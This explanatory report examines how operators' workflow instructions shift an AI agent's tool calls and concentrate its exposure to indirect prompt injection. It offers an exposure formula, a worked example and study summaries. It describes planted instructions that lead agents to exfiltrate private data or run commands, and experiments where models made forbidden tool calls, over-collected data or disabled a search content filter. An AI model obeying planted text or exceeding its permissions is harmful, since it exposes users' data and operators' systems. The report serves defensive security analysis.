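# How operator instructions concentrate AI agent traffic on particular attack surfaces

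## How an operator's instructions reach an agent and its tools

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search a website, query a database or run a command, and then act on the results. The agent's operator is the organisation or developer that deploys it. Operators write standing instructions for their agents. These usually include workflow instructions, which tell the agent how to do its work, such as which tool to try first or which command to run before finishing. Operators add workflow instructions to make an agent more accurate or cheaper to run, but the instructions also change how the agent's tool calls (single uses of a tool) are divided among its tools. An attacker who can corrupt only one tool would, other things being equal, choose one that the agent uses often.

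Suppose a software company has a customer support agent that can search the company's documentation server, look up accounts, read old tickets and search the web. The agent keeps giving outdated answers, so someone on the support team adds a line to its instructions telling it to check the documentation server first. Before the change, the agent opened the documentation in 300 of every 1,000 tasks (an invented figure). If the model follows the instruction, it will start nearly all of the next 1,000 tasks there, including billing questions that the documentation cannot answer. Anyone able to edit those pages, such as a contractor or an outsider with a stolen password, can now get text in front of the model about three times as often. The server's traffic share, the fraction of the agent's tool calls that go to it, has grown, even though the server and the agent's permissions are unchanged.

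OpenAI publishes a real instruction of this kind. It hosts a read-only documentation server for developers who use its products. The server offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Docs MCP*, OpenAI's setup page for the server, supplies a line for developers to paste into their agents' instructions so that the agents "reliably use" the server. The line begins "Always use the OpenAI developer documentation MCP server". Without it, developers have to ask for the server each time. OpenAI also publishes a companion instruction file that sends the agent to this server first for OpenAI questions, and then to official OpenAI domains. This probably makes developers safer, since an agent that goes straight to the publisher has less reason to look through search results. Workflow instructions can therefore direct traffic to well-guarded sources as well as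 weak ones.

### The agent loop

One user request can set off a long series of tool calls, because the model works in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of tools with their descriptions, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model answers the user. An agent might make hundreds of calls in a single turn.

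Other coding agents work in much the same way. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven of them and found the plain form of this cycle in nine. (Their word "harness" covers everything in an agent except the model.)

Two features of the loop matter for security. First, each new prompt in Codex begins with the previous one, so the model sees the workflow instruction every time it chooses a tool. Second, whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the instructions. If the agent fetches a paragraph from a web page on its third call, the model reads that paragraph when choosing the fourth.

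### Where workflow instructions sit, and who writes them

The system prompt is standing text that the model receives before the user's request in every session. For the support agent, the company writes it and customers normally never see it. For a coding agent, the vendor supplies most of it. Codex CLI is open source, and OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes a version of its prompt. An early line reads: "When searching for text or files, prefer using `rg`". The stated reason for preferring `rg`, a search program, is speed, and the line doesn't mention security. Barbaste and colleagues found a similar rule in a March 2026 source snapshot of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which tells the model not to use the general shell where a dedicated tool exists.

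The company that deploys a coding agent does not always control this layer. The same study found that Codex takes its operative prompts from a list that it refreshes from a remote server, with a bundled copy as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore rewrite a workflow instruction for every user without releasing a new version of the program.

Context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are usually written by a project's developers and kept in its code repository, where the agent loads them as instructions. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories and found that they grow like configuration code, through frequent small additions. Test procedures appeared in 75.9% of the files whose content they analysed, and security requirements in 14.8%. This suggests that developers mostly use these files to tell agents how to do the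 work, and seldom to warn them about risks.

How a context file gets into the prompt depends on the harness, and here Barbaste and colleagues found a good deal of variety:

- Claude Code gathers CLAUDE.md files at organisation, user and project level.
- Codex joins the AGENTS.md files it finds between the project's root folder and the current one, with the most deeply nested text last.
- Gemini CLI, from Google, merges files from three levels, subject to whether the user has marked the folder as trusted.
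- OpenCode, an open-source agent, can also fetch instruction files from a remote web address. It attaches nested files only when the agent reads something near them, so new instructions can arrive in the middle of a task.
- Hermes, from Nous Research, scans each file for signs of an attack and blocks the whole file if it finds one.
- Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, loads context files even from projects that the user has not trusted, and its developers state in their security documentation that they cannot protect against attacks through them.

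A skill is a reusable instruction file for a certain kind of task. Nine of the eleven agents support skills, and eight of those show the model only a short description at first and load the full text on demand. Authorship is less restricted for skills than for any other source of instructions. A user may write a skill or install one that a stranger published in an online registry, and Hermes writes its own from tasks it has completed.

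Tool descriptions act as instructions because the model reads them whenever it chooses a tool. Eight of the eleven agents support tools from MCP servers, and the server's publisher normally writes those tools' descriptions. Bolin notes that MCP servers may change their list of tools during a session, so the publisher can also change which tools the agent chooses from. Names can influence the choice too. OpenAI advises developers who have several servers to keep the names short and descriptive to help the agent select the right one.

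This spread of authors creates a problem for anyone who studies the subject. Researchers can download public context files by the thousand, whereas many companies keep their system prompts private, so context files often have to stand in for system prompts. They are only a proxy. Picture an engineer who downloads an open-source library and starts Claude Code inside it. The agent loads a CLAUDE.md by the library's maintainers, who are neither the operator of the agent nor its user, and who may have quite different aims from both. (There is an exception. A company's IT department can install a CLAUDE.md on every machine that no individual setting can switch off, and that text does come from the operator.)

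Context files also enter the prompt at a different point from the system prompt. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the model receives the content of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, with "no guarantee of strict compliance". Codex also inserts AGENTS.md as a user message, which ranks below system and developer messages. In some agents, a line in a system prompt may therefore bind the model at least as firmly as the same line in a context file, in which case studies of context files would understate the effect. But the ranking is not universal. The prompt of Mistral Vibe, the coding agent from the French company Mistral, sets out seven levels of precedence, and Barbaste and colleagues report that a repository's AGENTS.md ranks above the prompt's own defaults. OpenAI has also trained its Codex models to follow AGENTS.md closely. The size of the error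 in these studies, and perhaps its direction, will vary between harnesses.

### Why a tool that only reads can be a surface

A surface is one tool or data channel through which an attacker could influence the agent. Like tools that send money or delete files, search and retrieval tools can be dangerous. They expose the agent to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads while doing its task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this early on in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and they showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called its other functions.

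*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in a typical case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an external source that the agent consults. An attacker outside this group needs only to place text where the agent will look, and never has to contact the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, API responses and database records as possible places.

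Because the agent works in a loop, an attacker who corrupts one tool can do damage through another. The documentation server in the support example cannot change a customer's account, but its pages enter the prompt. If one of them contains a sentence written as an instruction, the model may act on it at the next step, using the account tool. The same survey describes a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Hostile text in project files, including the documentation of third-party packages, caused the agent to run arbitrary shell commands during routine work.

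Vendors treat reading as risky in their own advice. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends that a person approve every operation of an MCP tool, including reads. By default, Codex takes web results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

### The claim in four links

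The argument that operator instructions concentrate risk has several steps, some much better supported than others. No single study appears to have measured all of them in one deployed system.

1. Instructions shift calls. When an operator names a tool, the agent uses it more. Researchers have measured this in controlled experiments on tool choice, though less often in agents at work with real customers.

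2. Calls meet hostile content. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages per million addresses, which sounds negligible. The pages, however, sat on only 285 of some 24.8 million hosts. Hostile text clumps, so the average for the web reveals little about the particular source that an operator has told its agent to use. The count needs care in both directions. Site owners had planted about 80% of the instructions themselves, and many of the texts served to detect or repel AI visitors, with no theft in view. On the other side, the search relied on known phrases and would have missed an attacker who worded things differently.

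3. Some attacks work. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials across 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8% of trials, with smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Those trials used instructions already lying about on the web, most of them crude and copied from a few templates. An attacker who studies a particular agent should do better, and purpose-built attacks in benchmarks do. An operator's instruction might also lead the model to trust the source it names, which would strengthen this link as well as the first, but that is conjecture.

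4. Defences matter most where the first three coincide. This link is an inference. If a tool receives many calls, returns text that outsiders can write, and feeds a model that sometimes obeys such text, then a filter or a restriction on that tool should prevent more harm than the same measure on a tool that lacks one of these conditions. Traffic alone does not settle the matter, since exposure also depends on what a successful attack would cost. A documentation server that three trusted employees maintain may need little attention even if the agent opens it in every task. The support company's new line becomes a serious concern if customers can edit the pages, or if the server also indexes a public forum.

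## How to calculate exposure when some tools are used far more than others

Opening the documentation in every task may put a support agent in more danger, depending on who can edit those pages, how often the model follows hostile instructions and what the agent could then do. Security researchers have tried for more than twenty years to quantify similar risks in ordinary software. Much of that work starts from the attack surface, roughly the set of places where an attacker could get into a system. *Attack Surface Definitions*, by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, reviews the literature because professionals use the term to mean different things. The best-known measures count the ways into a system but not how often anyone uses them.

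### Measures that count ways in

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, assesses whether a new version of Windows is more secure than the last by counting opportunities for attack. It doesn't count known bugs, because the bug that matters may be one that nobody has found. Howard, who worked at Microsoft, had already listed 17 features that made good targets, and the paper adds three more. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the system's score. An open network socket adds 1.0. A service (a program running in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights.

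The scores roughly matched experience. Windows NT 4.0 with IIS, Microsoft's web server, scored 598.3 as installed and 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist. Machines locked down this way escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through IIS. Howard and colleagues still warned against relying heavily on the total, because it adds sockets, accounts and scripts together as if they were the same kind of thing.

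Usage does not affect the score. A socket adds 1.0 whether it receives ten connections a day or ten million. The authors saw this as an advantage when comparing systems because they did not have to assign probabilities to attacks.

In a later refinement, Pratyusa Manadhata and Wing weighted each entry point by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort needed to reach it. A function that runs with administrator rights and accepts anonymous requests would have a high ratio, which requiring a login would lower. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* builds on this ratio by adding data from MITRE's public catalogues of software vulnerabilities and weaknesses. An agent's operator also needs to know about damage and effort, but the ratio doesn't account for how often each entry point is used.

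Some newer measures for AI agents also leave out how often each tool is used. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface at each step as the number of medium- or high-risk tools visible to the model. A second version gives an irreversible high-risk tool four times the weight of a reversible medium-risk one, so transferring money counts for more than updating a calendar event. This is a sensible way to decide which tools to hide from an agent. But the support company's new line would not change the result, because the agent can see the same tools before and after. A read-only documentation server would probably rank as low risk and add nothing to the count.

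### Measures that count use

John Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* describes a way to divide software testing effort according to use. Testers first draw up an operational profile, a list of everything the system does with the probability of each operation. They then divide their effort in proportion to those probabilities, with adjustments for operations whose failure would be especially serious. In Musa's example, a service that forwards phone calls, testers had 500 test cases and allocated 17% of them, or 85, to processing fax calls.

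Musa was concerned with accidental failures. A fax call does not fail more often because someone has noticed that it is popular, but an attacker may well choose a tool for that reason. His method is still useful to operators because a workflow instruction changes the agent's operational profile. If the support company tested its agent when the agent rarely opened the documentation, it probably spent little effort on hostile documentation pages, and its test results may no longer describe the agent it is running. Musa also found that usage data were usually easier to get than engineers expected, and he thought a profile with errors was far better than none. For an agent, the obvious source of these data is a log of its tool calls.

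Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015), in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, estimated an attack surface from evidence of use. When a program crashes, the computer can record a stack trace, which lists the code involved just before the crash. If a user's activity reached that code, an attacker's might too. They collected traces from Windows 8 and marked every binary (a compiled program file) that appeared in one. The marked binaries made up 48.4% of the total and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities.

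A trial on the Firefox browser narrowed the search much further. *Automated Attack Surface Approximation* (Theisen, 2015) reports that 8.4% of Firefox's files contained 72.1% of its known vulnerabilities. This counts only known vulnerabilities, and people may find more flaws in code that gets a lot of use, which would make the method look better than it is.

Both trials treated use as a yes or no. A single crash put a file on the attack surface, and further crashes did not change its status. Theisen and colleagues did record how often each file appeared, and a quick look at the data led them to suspect that frequency was related to the discovery of vulnerabilities, but they left weighting files by frequency for future work. Of these measures, only Musa's operational profile fully accounts for how often people use something, and Musa did not design it with attackers in mind.

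### A formula for exposure

An operator needs both halves: how often the agent uses a tool, and what an attacker could do with it. The formula below is a synthesis of the ideas above and does not appear in any of those works. For each surface *i*:

exposure*ᵢ* = calls per task × chance that a call returns attacker-written content × chance that the attack works × harm

- Calls per task is the agent's version of Musa's operational profile.
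- The chance of attacker-written content depends mostly on who can write to the source. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five kinds of attacker: outsiders with no special access, people who control content the agent might read, people who tamper with its software components, insiders, and whoever has taken over a service it relies on. Anyone who can publish a web page may reach an agent through web search. A closed documentation server is exposed mainly to insiders and to someone who has broken in.
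- The chance that the attack works is the fraction of calls returning hostile content after which the agent does what the attacker wants.
- Harm is the average cost of such a success.

Multiplying by the number of tasks in a period gives the expected harm over that period, and adding the results for all surfaces gives the exposure of the whole agent. Instruction-induced exposure is the total with the workflow instruction minus the total without it, and it can be negative. An instruction that sends the agent to one source often takes calls away from another, so an operator who looks only at the named source will miss part of the effect.

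The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It uses averages, although hostile content tends to come in clusters. A rate of one bad call in 10,000 might come from a page that sits unnoticed for a year, or from a single afternoon when someone had control of the server. It also has no separate term for any extra trust an agent places in a source because an instruction names it, so an operator who suspects this effect would have to enter a higher chance that an attack succeeds when the instruction is present.

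### A worked example

Suppose the support company's agent handles 100,000 tasks. The new line raises documentation calls from 0.1 to 1.5 per task, because the agent now opens the documentation first and often goes back for a second page. Web searches fall from 0.5 to 0.2 per task. Attacker-written content appears in 1 of every 10,000 documentation calls and 1 of every 2,000 searches. On both surfaces, 10% of the calls that return such content lead to a hijack, in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Every hijack does the same amount of harm. All these figures are invented, though the 10% is a little above the highest rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured for the mostly crude instructions they found on the web.

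| | Documentation, before | Documentation, after | Web search, before | Web search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Calls returning hostile content | 1 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Expected hijacks | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Hijacks prevented by halving attack success | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The expected number of hijacks barely changes, from 2.6 to 2.5, but documentation's share of them rises from about 4% to 60%. Someone who tracked only the agent's overall risk would conclude that the new line had no effect.

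That changes where the company should spend its money. If it can afford only one filter, which would halve the success rate of attacks on a single surface, the best place for it depends on the line in the instructions. Before someone added the line, a filter on web search would have prevented 25 times as many hijacks as one on the documentation. Now a filter on the documentation would prevent 0.75 hijacks, compared with 0.5 for one on web search. A company that chose the best place for its filter before the change would therefore have it on web search, where it is now less useful.

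Traffic share alone would have overstated the exposure from documentation. Documentation's share of the calls to these two tools rose from 17% to 88%, but it accounted for only 60% of the hijacks, because a documentation call is one-fifth as likely to return hostile content as a web search.

The example is also close to the break-even point. The instruction adds 1.4 documentation calls per task and removes only 0.3 searches, or nearly five new calls for each search avoided. If attacks are equally likely to succeed on both surfaces, hostile content has to be nearly five times rarer in the documentation than on the web for the agent to break even. Here it is exactly five times rarer, so the instruction makes the agent slightly safer. If hostile content appeared in 1 of 9,000 documentation calls instead of 1 of 10,000, the instruction would make the agent slightly less safe. An instruction that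 replaced each search with a single documentation call would be much easier to justify, since hostile content would then only have to be rarer in the documentation than on the web.

### What happens when attackers adapt

The least realistic assumption in the example so far is that attackers don't adapt to the agent's traffic. Suppose one of them notices how often the agent reads the documentation and gets hostile text into 1 of every 1,000 calls, ten times the earlier rate. The 150,000 documentation calls now return hostile content 150 times, causing 15 hijacks. Web search adds one more, for a total of 16.

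Without the company's instruction, the same corruption would have produced one hijack through the documentation and 2.5 through web search, or 3.5 in all. The exposure caused by the instruction has gone from slightly negative (0.1 fewer hijacks) to 12.5 extra hijacks, even though the company hasn't changed the instruction.

The instruction also changes the attacker's incentives. Corrupting 1 in 1,000 documentation calls used to yield one hijack per 100,000 tasks and now yields 15. If breaking into the server costs the attacker as much as five hijacks are worth, the attack becomes profitable only after the instruction is added. An operator who sends the agent to a source because it has measured little hostile content there could therefore be relying on a figure that the instruction itself will change.

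The effect may be only partial, for three reasons. An attacker first has to learn about the instruction, which is harder if it is in a private system prompt than if it is in a public context file or published by a vendor. The source may also be so hard to corrupt that a handful of hijacks would not justify the effort. Finally, the shift may run in only one direction, because people who plant hostile text on the open web are targeting any agent that reads it and have little reason to stop when one company decides to search less.

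Attackers have more incentive to compromise a server when many operators send their agents to it. If a thousand companies paste the same line about a documentation server into their agents' instructions, one break-in can reach all of those agents, which can make the server worth attacking even if none of the companies would be worth attacking alone. Each operator might calculate its own exposure correctly and still overlook this, because the attacker considers the combined exposure of all the operators. This is a theory about rational attackers, and how far real attackers choose targets based on operators' defaults is an empirical question.

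### A single point of failure, or a single point to guard

Security specialists argued over a similar problem in the early 2000s, when most personal computers ran Windows. One side held that this software monoculture was dangerous because a single flaw could bring down a huge number of machines at once. The other side replied that a common system was easier to understand, patch and defend, and that a mixture of systems would give defenders more flaws to deal with.

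The history of IIS, Microsoft's web server, shows that a single default can expose many users, but also that the vendor who controls it can change it for everyone. Microsoft shipped Windows 2000 with IIS already running. Many people whose machines caught the Code Red and Nimda worms did not know they were running it, and Howard and colleagues mention that one of the three of them was among these users. In Windows Server 2003, turning on IIS raised the attack-surface score only slightly.

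Spreading calls across several servers gives a company more frequent but smaller incidents, while the expected number of hostile calls stays the same. Suppose each documentation server has a 1% chance per year of being compromised. A company that sends all its documentation calls to one server has a 1% chance of a break-in that affects every call. If it splits the calls evenly among five independent servers, it has about a 5% chance of at least one break-in, which will usually affect a fifth of the calls.

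Whether it is better to send traffic to one server or spread it across five depends on how the harm adds up. If any hijacked session can copy the whole customer database, the first success does nearly all the damage, and using five servers gives attackers five chances to succeed. If each hijack costs one refund, the expected loss is the same either way, but a small company might prefer frequent small losses to a single loss that could bankrupt it.

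Calls are also cheaper to guard when they are concentrated on one server. In the worked example, a filter on the documentation prevents 0.75 hijacks. If the same calls were spread over five servers that each needed their own filter, the company would have to pay for five filters to get the same result. It would also have five sets of permissions to check and five publishers to trust. The index behind Codex's web results offers a similar saving, because OpenAI can inspect one collection of pages instead of the live web.

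This advantage depends on someone doing the guarding. A company that runs its own documentation server can restrict who edits it, review changes and filter what the agent receives, so concentration is probably worth the risk. The tradeoff is much worse when the instruction points to a public forum or to a small outside supplier whose security the operator can't inspect. The operator can still filter the text before it enters the prompt, but can't control who writes it.

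### The lethal trifecta and the harm term

The worked example gave every hijack the same cost. In practice, the cost depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for one serious kind of harm, the theft of private data. He warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
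- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

If an agent can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it fetch the private data and send it to them. Sometimes a single tool provides all three abilities. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone might have filed, open private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed their contents. Data may also leave through actions that look harmless, such as loading an image from a web address or giving the user a link to click.

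In the exposure formula, untrusted content mainly affects the second term, the chance that a call returns something an attacker wrote. Private data and external communication affect the harm term. Harm therefore depends more on the whole agent than on the tool the attacker corrupts. If the support agent can look up accounts and send email, a hostile documentation page could lead to the theft of customer records. If the agent has no email tool or any other way to send data out, that page can't cause a leak, however often the agent reads it.

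A workflow instruction can raise the harm term without giving the agent any new tool. Before the support company added its line, the agent opened the documentation mostly for technical questions, and many of those tasks probably never accessed an account. Now it also opens the documentation at the start of billing tasks, just before it looks up the customer's details, so more sessions contain both untrusted text and private data. This is an inference from how the agent loop works, but an operator could check it by counting the logged sessions that use both tools.

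Reducing the harm an attack can do has one clear advantage over filtering. Removing the agent's means of sending data out, for example, does not depend on recognising the attack. A filter that really stopped 95% of attacks would cut the 15 hijacks in the adapted example to fewer than one. But Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim such figures, and points out that hostile instructions can take an endless variety of forms and that 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker who can keep rewording the text until something gets through will succeed more often than the average suggests.

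*MATRA* (2026), a study of how to model threats to agents, makes the same argument about harm in general. It argues that because current defences cannot reduce the chance of a successful injection to zero, the impact depends on what the agent's tools and permissions allow. It recommends limits such as read-only database access and lists of permitted commands.

Willison's trifecta covers data theft, but an agent that meets only one or two of its three conditions can still cause harm. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that obeys an instruction planted in a project's introductory file and runs a hostile program, which can damage the machine without any access to private data. A support agent that can issue refunds could also lose the company money without opening a customer's file.

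## Experiments on what makes an agent choose a tool

In the worked example, one new line raised the support agent's documentation calls from 0.1 to 1.5 per task. Those figures were fictional, but a jump that big is plausible. In one experiment, coding agents ran a program called uv 1.6 times per task when their context file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. The mention probably didn't cause all of that difference. Tool choice also depends on how a publisher describes a tool and where it comes in the list, and models favour some tools without any prompting.

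### Coding agents with and without context files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether context files help coding agents complete their work. The study used four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark of 300 real issues from popular Python projects. Those projects had no context files, so each agent generated one with the command its vendor recommends. The second was a set of 138 tasks that the researchers built from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had already added context files. The researchers ran each of these 138 tasks without a context file, with a generated file and with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all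 the tests.

The files made no significant difference to success rates. Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by about 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. But every kind of file made the agents more expensive to run. Generated files increased the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files increased it by no more than 19% on average, although GPT-5.2's cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

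The agents cost more because they followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched and read more of the code, and used each project's own tools more. Someone who checks a new instruction only by whether the agent still finishes its tasks can miss such a change, because the success rate can stay the same while the agent's calls move to different tools.

To count those calls, the researchers had another language model label each shell command with the program it ran. They then compared tasks whose context file mentioned a tool with tasks whose file did not:

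| Tool | Uses per task when the file mentions it | Uses per task when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| uv, which installs Python packages and runs code | 1.6 | fewer than 0.01 |
| Tools specific to one repository | 2.5 | fewer than 0.05 |

Some extra calls were unrelated to following advice. GPT-5.1 mini often searched for the context file and read it, sometimes more than once, even though Codex had already put the text in its prompt. It did this only when a context file existed.

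### How much of the difference the mention causes

Mentioning uv appeared to multiply its use by more than 160, but that figure is almost certainly too high, because developers tend to mention a tool when their project needs it. For example, one of the 12 repositories is opshin, a compiler for a specialised language. An agent fixing a bug in opshin has good reason to run the opshin command whether or not a file recommends it, while an agent working on another project has nothing to run it on. Comparing tasks that mention a tool with tasks that don't therefore partly means comparing different projects.

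The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for uv than for the repository-specific tools, because the researchers had installed uv in the environment for all 138 new tasks. Agents could have used it in any of those projects, but they rarely did unless a file mentioned it. However, a project built around uv usually contains other signs of it, such as a configuration file, and these might have led some agents to use uv without being told to.

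A fairer test keeps the task the same and changes only the context file. Gloaguen and colleagues also ran this test, and agents used uv and repository-specific tools more with a file than without one. This is good evidence that context files cause extra calls to particular tools. However, the researchers averaged the increase over all tasks, including those whose files never mention the tool, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a single mention. The figure of 1.6 against 0.01 comes from the weaker comparison.

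Adding a file also changes many things at once. The developers' files averaged 641 words, and an agent might run uv because of a direct order, an example command or a description of how the project works. In another test, with GPT-5.2, the researchers removed only the section on tools from the generated files. The cost per task fell from $0.33 to $0.27 on SWE-bench Lite but barely changed on the new tasks. They reported cost and accuracy for these runs but not the number of calls to each tool, which would have come much closer to isolating the effect of a workflow instruction.

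A bigger gap for security is that web access made up less than 1% of the agents' tool calls, so these results mostly concern programs on the agent's own machine. Those programs can still be attack surfaces. For example, uv may download code that a stranger published when it installs a package. But agents that rarely went online provide little evidence about what happens when the support company tells an agent to read one source before another.

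### When the total number of calls stays the same

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment that came closer to testing a system prompt. In one condition, Khatri put a project's entire AGENTS.md into Claude Code's system prompt. Codex had no equivalent setting, so its copy went at the start of the user's request. In the other two conditions, the agents received either no context file or notes they could open when they wanted. Codex attempted 17 tasks from three Python repositories and Claude Code attempted 15 of them, with three runs per task in each condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

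Neither agent became measurably better or worse at solving tasks, although an experiment this size could easily miss even a large effect. Codex averaged 32 tool calls in all three conditions, and Claude Code's total didn't change significantly either.

This appears to contradict Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that context files led to more steps. But calls can shift between tools even when the total stays flat. If an agent makes 32 calls and ten of them move from web search to a documentation server, the total is still 32, but the documentation server's share of calls rises by about 31 percentage points.

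Khatri found a hint of such a shift in opshin, whose context file warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per run. The average fell to 2.44 with the file in its system prompt, and to 1.67 when it could look up the same text. Claude Code ran smaller, targeted tests instead. The evidence is weak because it comes from four tasks, one of which showed the opposite, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the main analysis. If the pattern holds up, an operator could redirect an agent's calls just by mentioning that a tool is slow.

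### A system prompt that tells agents to call tools first

The clearest experiment on operator-style text is in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a safety study that gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance. A user then tried to get each model to do something forbidden, such as opening confidential patient records. The basic system prompt told the model to use the available tools to help the user. A second version also told it to check whether a request was authorised before calling any tool. A third encouraged tool use and began, "Always call the relevant tools first to gather information before responding." This wording is very close to the support company's instruction to its agent, except that it doesn't name a tool.

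The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model attempted at least one forbidden call. Each figure comes from roughly 750 runs.

| Model | Basic prompt | Told to check first | Encouraged to call tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 75 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 85 |

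Encouragement raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in five of the six models, though the two smallest increases, for Claude and Kimi, were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling those five models to check first lowered the rate by more than encouragement raised it. One likely reason is that the basic prompt already told the models to use their tools and the user was already pressing them to make the call, so encouragement could add little.

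DeepSeek used tools less when Cartagena and Teixeira's prompt encouraged it to use them. Its average fell from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. They could not explain why. A company that has measured how an instruction affects one model would therefore be unwise to assume it will affect another the same way.

The harmless tasks in this study are more relevant to ordinary operators, because nobody was trying to manipulate the agent. The researchers wrote 12 requests that a model could fulfil using permitted data and ran them nearly 3,900 times. Models made a forbidden call in 1.8% of runs with the basic prompt and 7.7% with the encouraging one. In one of these tasks, DeepSeek had to check a single logging setting. It found the value, then made a second call that retrieved the entire configuration. The encouraging prompt therefore led models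 to collect data that their tasks didn't need, as well as changing how they responded to manipulation.

These results concern whether a model calls a tool at all. Cartagena and Teixeira did not test which tool a model chooses when two could do the same job and the instructions say to prefer one.

### Instructions that change the settings of a call

An agent can also choose the right tool and use it badly. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store facts about their users from earlier conversations. In one of its 105 scenarios, an agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick check of the data over a thorough one. Across eight models, irrelevant memories like this one made 38% to 83% of the critical settings worse, compared with 5% to 12% for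 neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to provoke this kind of mistake, so the results don't show how common it is in practice.

The researchers also wrote system prompts that explicitly told a model to show a trait such as impatience, or its opposite, in every decision about tools. They used these prompts to find the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to each trait in one model, Llama 3.3 70B, not to measure which tools the model chose. The irrelevant memories pushed the model in the same direction as the explicit instructions. When the researchers pushed it in the opposite direction, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

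For an operator, this means text can work like an instruction even if nobody wrote it as one. The settings of a tool call can also change exposure without changing the tool's share of traffic. Dabas and colleagues also tested copies of real tool interfaces, and in one case a model turned off the content filter on a web search for a school programme. A log that recorded only tool names would have shown a normal search.

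### How publishers can attract calls with a description

Publishers, who normally write their own tools' descriptions, have an obvious reason to exaggerate if they want more traffic.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well editing a tool's description gets agents to choose it. They took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, each with one suitable tool, and added a second tool that did the same thing. They changed only the second tool's description. They ran each request with the tools in both orders to cancel out any preference for whichever came first.

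Adding one sentence to a tool's description was enough to get it most of the calls. The sentence described the tool as the "most effective function for this purpose", to be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio was 7.8 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Both ratios rose above 11 to 1 when the researchers combined the sentence with other additions, such as a usage example and a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool.

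Milder wording had smaller effects. A sentence asking models to call the tool whenever possible gave it a 3 to 1 advantage with GPT-4.1 and 2 to 1 with Qwen. GPT-4.1 also preferred a tool described as actively maintained, by more than 4 to 1. These sentences give no evidence that the tool is better, and in this experiment it was no better than the alternative.

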